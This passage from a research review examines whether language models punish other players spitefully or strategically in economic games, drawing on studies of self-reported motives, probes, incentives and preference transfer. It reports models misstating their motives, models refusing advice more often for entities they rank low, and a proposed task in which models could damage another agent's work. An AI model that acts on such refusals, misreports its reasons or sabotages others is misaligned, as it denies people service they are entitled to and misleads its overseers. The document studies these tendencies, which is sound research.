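With k = 0.5, the spiteful responder rejects anything below one third. A proposer who knows this offers a third, but offers a self-interested responder almost nothing. Training that rewards points would therefore favour the spiteful responder, even if its choices took no account of future offers. This advantage depends on whether proposers can recognise the spite.

The reader accepted this explanation, and another reply added that spite might begin as a strategy and become a goal in itself during training. How a tendency began therefore doesn't settle whether it is still strategic. Removing the benefit is a more informative test, because a system that punishes strategically should stop when it believes nobody will ever learn of the punishment.

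### Asking the model for its motive

Asking a model why it punished is an unreliable way to learn its motives. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that models mostly denied envy when asked directly, but average envy ratings were between 4.7 and 6.7 on a seven-point scale when models completed a questionnaire about being outperformed by another model.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares a model's statements about motives with its internal activity. Google's Gemma 4 12B read about a doctor who reported a colleague's fraudulent billing, then rated possible motives for the report, both kind and hostile. Reporting a wrongdoer resembles third-party punishment. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to detect each motive in other short texts. They put the probe's readings and the model's ratings on one scale, with 1 for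 texts that state the motive and 0 for texts that state its opposite.

When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, the internal reading for concern for others was 0.05, but the model's own rating was 0.79. For duty, the internal reading was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18. For intent to harm the colleague, the two did not differ significantly, at 0.10 and −0.02. The model therefore exaggerated good motives in its ratings, but the researchers found no sign that it was concealing malice.

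In a similar story about an insurance employee, a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues appeared in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's explanations and 0 to 1 percent of the model's. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, such a motive appeared in 55 to 93 percent of the model's explanations.

Wu and Shi studied how a model explains someone else's conduct, so their result applies only indirectly to its explanations of its own choices. The result is still a reason for caution when a model says it fined a player out of fairness. Probes could help, but only if researchers show that the probes detect the model's own reasons and not just the subject of the text. A probe can also miss a motive that the model represents in some other way.

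### Remembered games and worthless points

A model that has memorized a famous experiment may also misapply it to other problems. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) reports an early example, in which Google's chatbot Bard treated a different decision problem as an ultimatum game. When the researchers corrected it, Bard accurately explained that the other player could not reject anything, but it did not revise its estimate of what people would do until they asked again.

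A model can thus know the rules and still give an answer that suits another game. Changing the rules while keeping the familiar story is a good way to detect this. In Bin Tareaf's version, where a refusal earned 40 points, DeepSeek-R1-Distill adjusted its cutoff to match, which is hard to explain as recall of the usual results. The impunity game has published results too, so researchers should also test stories and payoffs of their own.

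Points may mean little to a model, or the model may misread them. In Huynh and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their usual size. In a punishment game, the same mistake could look like willingness to take a loss to hurt someone.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether outcomes that models prefer can motivate them. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough to predict further choices with 94 percent accuracy on average. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They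 told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low.

Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2 percent of decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The models could have done better, because when they were directly told to make an effort, their work won 76.8 percent of its comparisons. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse. The models may not have believed the promises, but points in a game are no more real than the promised outcomes. If a preferred outcome does not act as an incentive, giving up points may not be much of a sacrifice for a model, and a "costly" punishment may be weak evidence of how much it would risk to punish someone in another setting.

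### Preferences in advice and in other tasks

Models' preferences carry over to some other tasks. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested five unnamed frontier models from two developers. The researchers first had each model compare 72 entities, then observed how it treated those entities in separate conversations with a simulated user.

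All five models advised the user to donate to the entities the models themselves preferred (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). They also refused to give advice more often when it involved entities they ranked low (rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Nobody had told them to act on their preferences, but the prompt described the choice as subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

The models' preferences had a much weaker effect on the quality of their work. The models answered reading questions after being told in the prompt that correct answers would lead to a donation. Two were slightly more accurate when the donation went to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no significant relationship. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. On longer tasks that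 required tools, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect, but they had too few trials to rule out a small one.

Transfer was strongest when the second task resembled the first. Choosing which entity deserves a donation is similar to choosing which entity one prefers, but answering a reading question is not. By analogy, a model that fines free riders in a game may be more likely to advise a user to retaliate against an unfair partner than to do worse work for that partner. This is a guess, because neither Slama and colleagues nor Zhou and Ackerman measured punishment.

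Researchers could check whether punishment in a game predicts conduct elsewhere by giving the same models a punishment game and a longer task in which another agent breaks an agreement. In the task, each model could continue working, stop cooperating, or spend some of its limited time damaging the other agent's work. Damaging that work would reduce the model's progress on its own assignment, a more meaningful sacrifice than losing points. If the models that punish most in the game also do this most often, and only after the agreement is broken, the game would be measuring a tendency that also affects behavior outside it.
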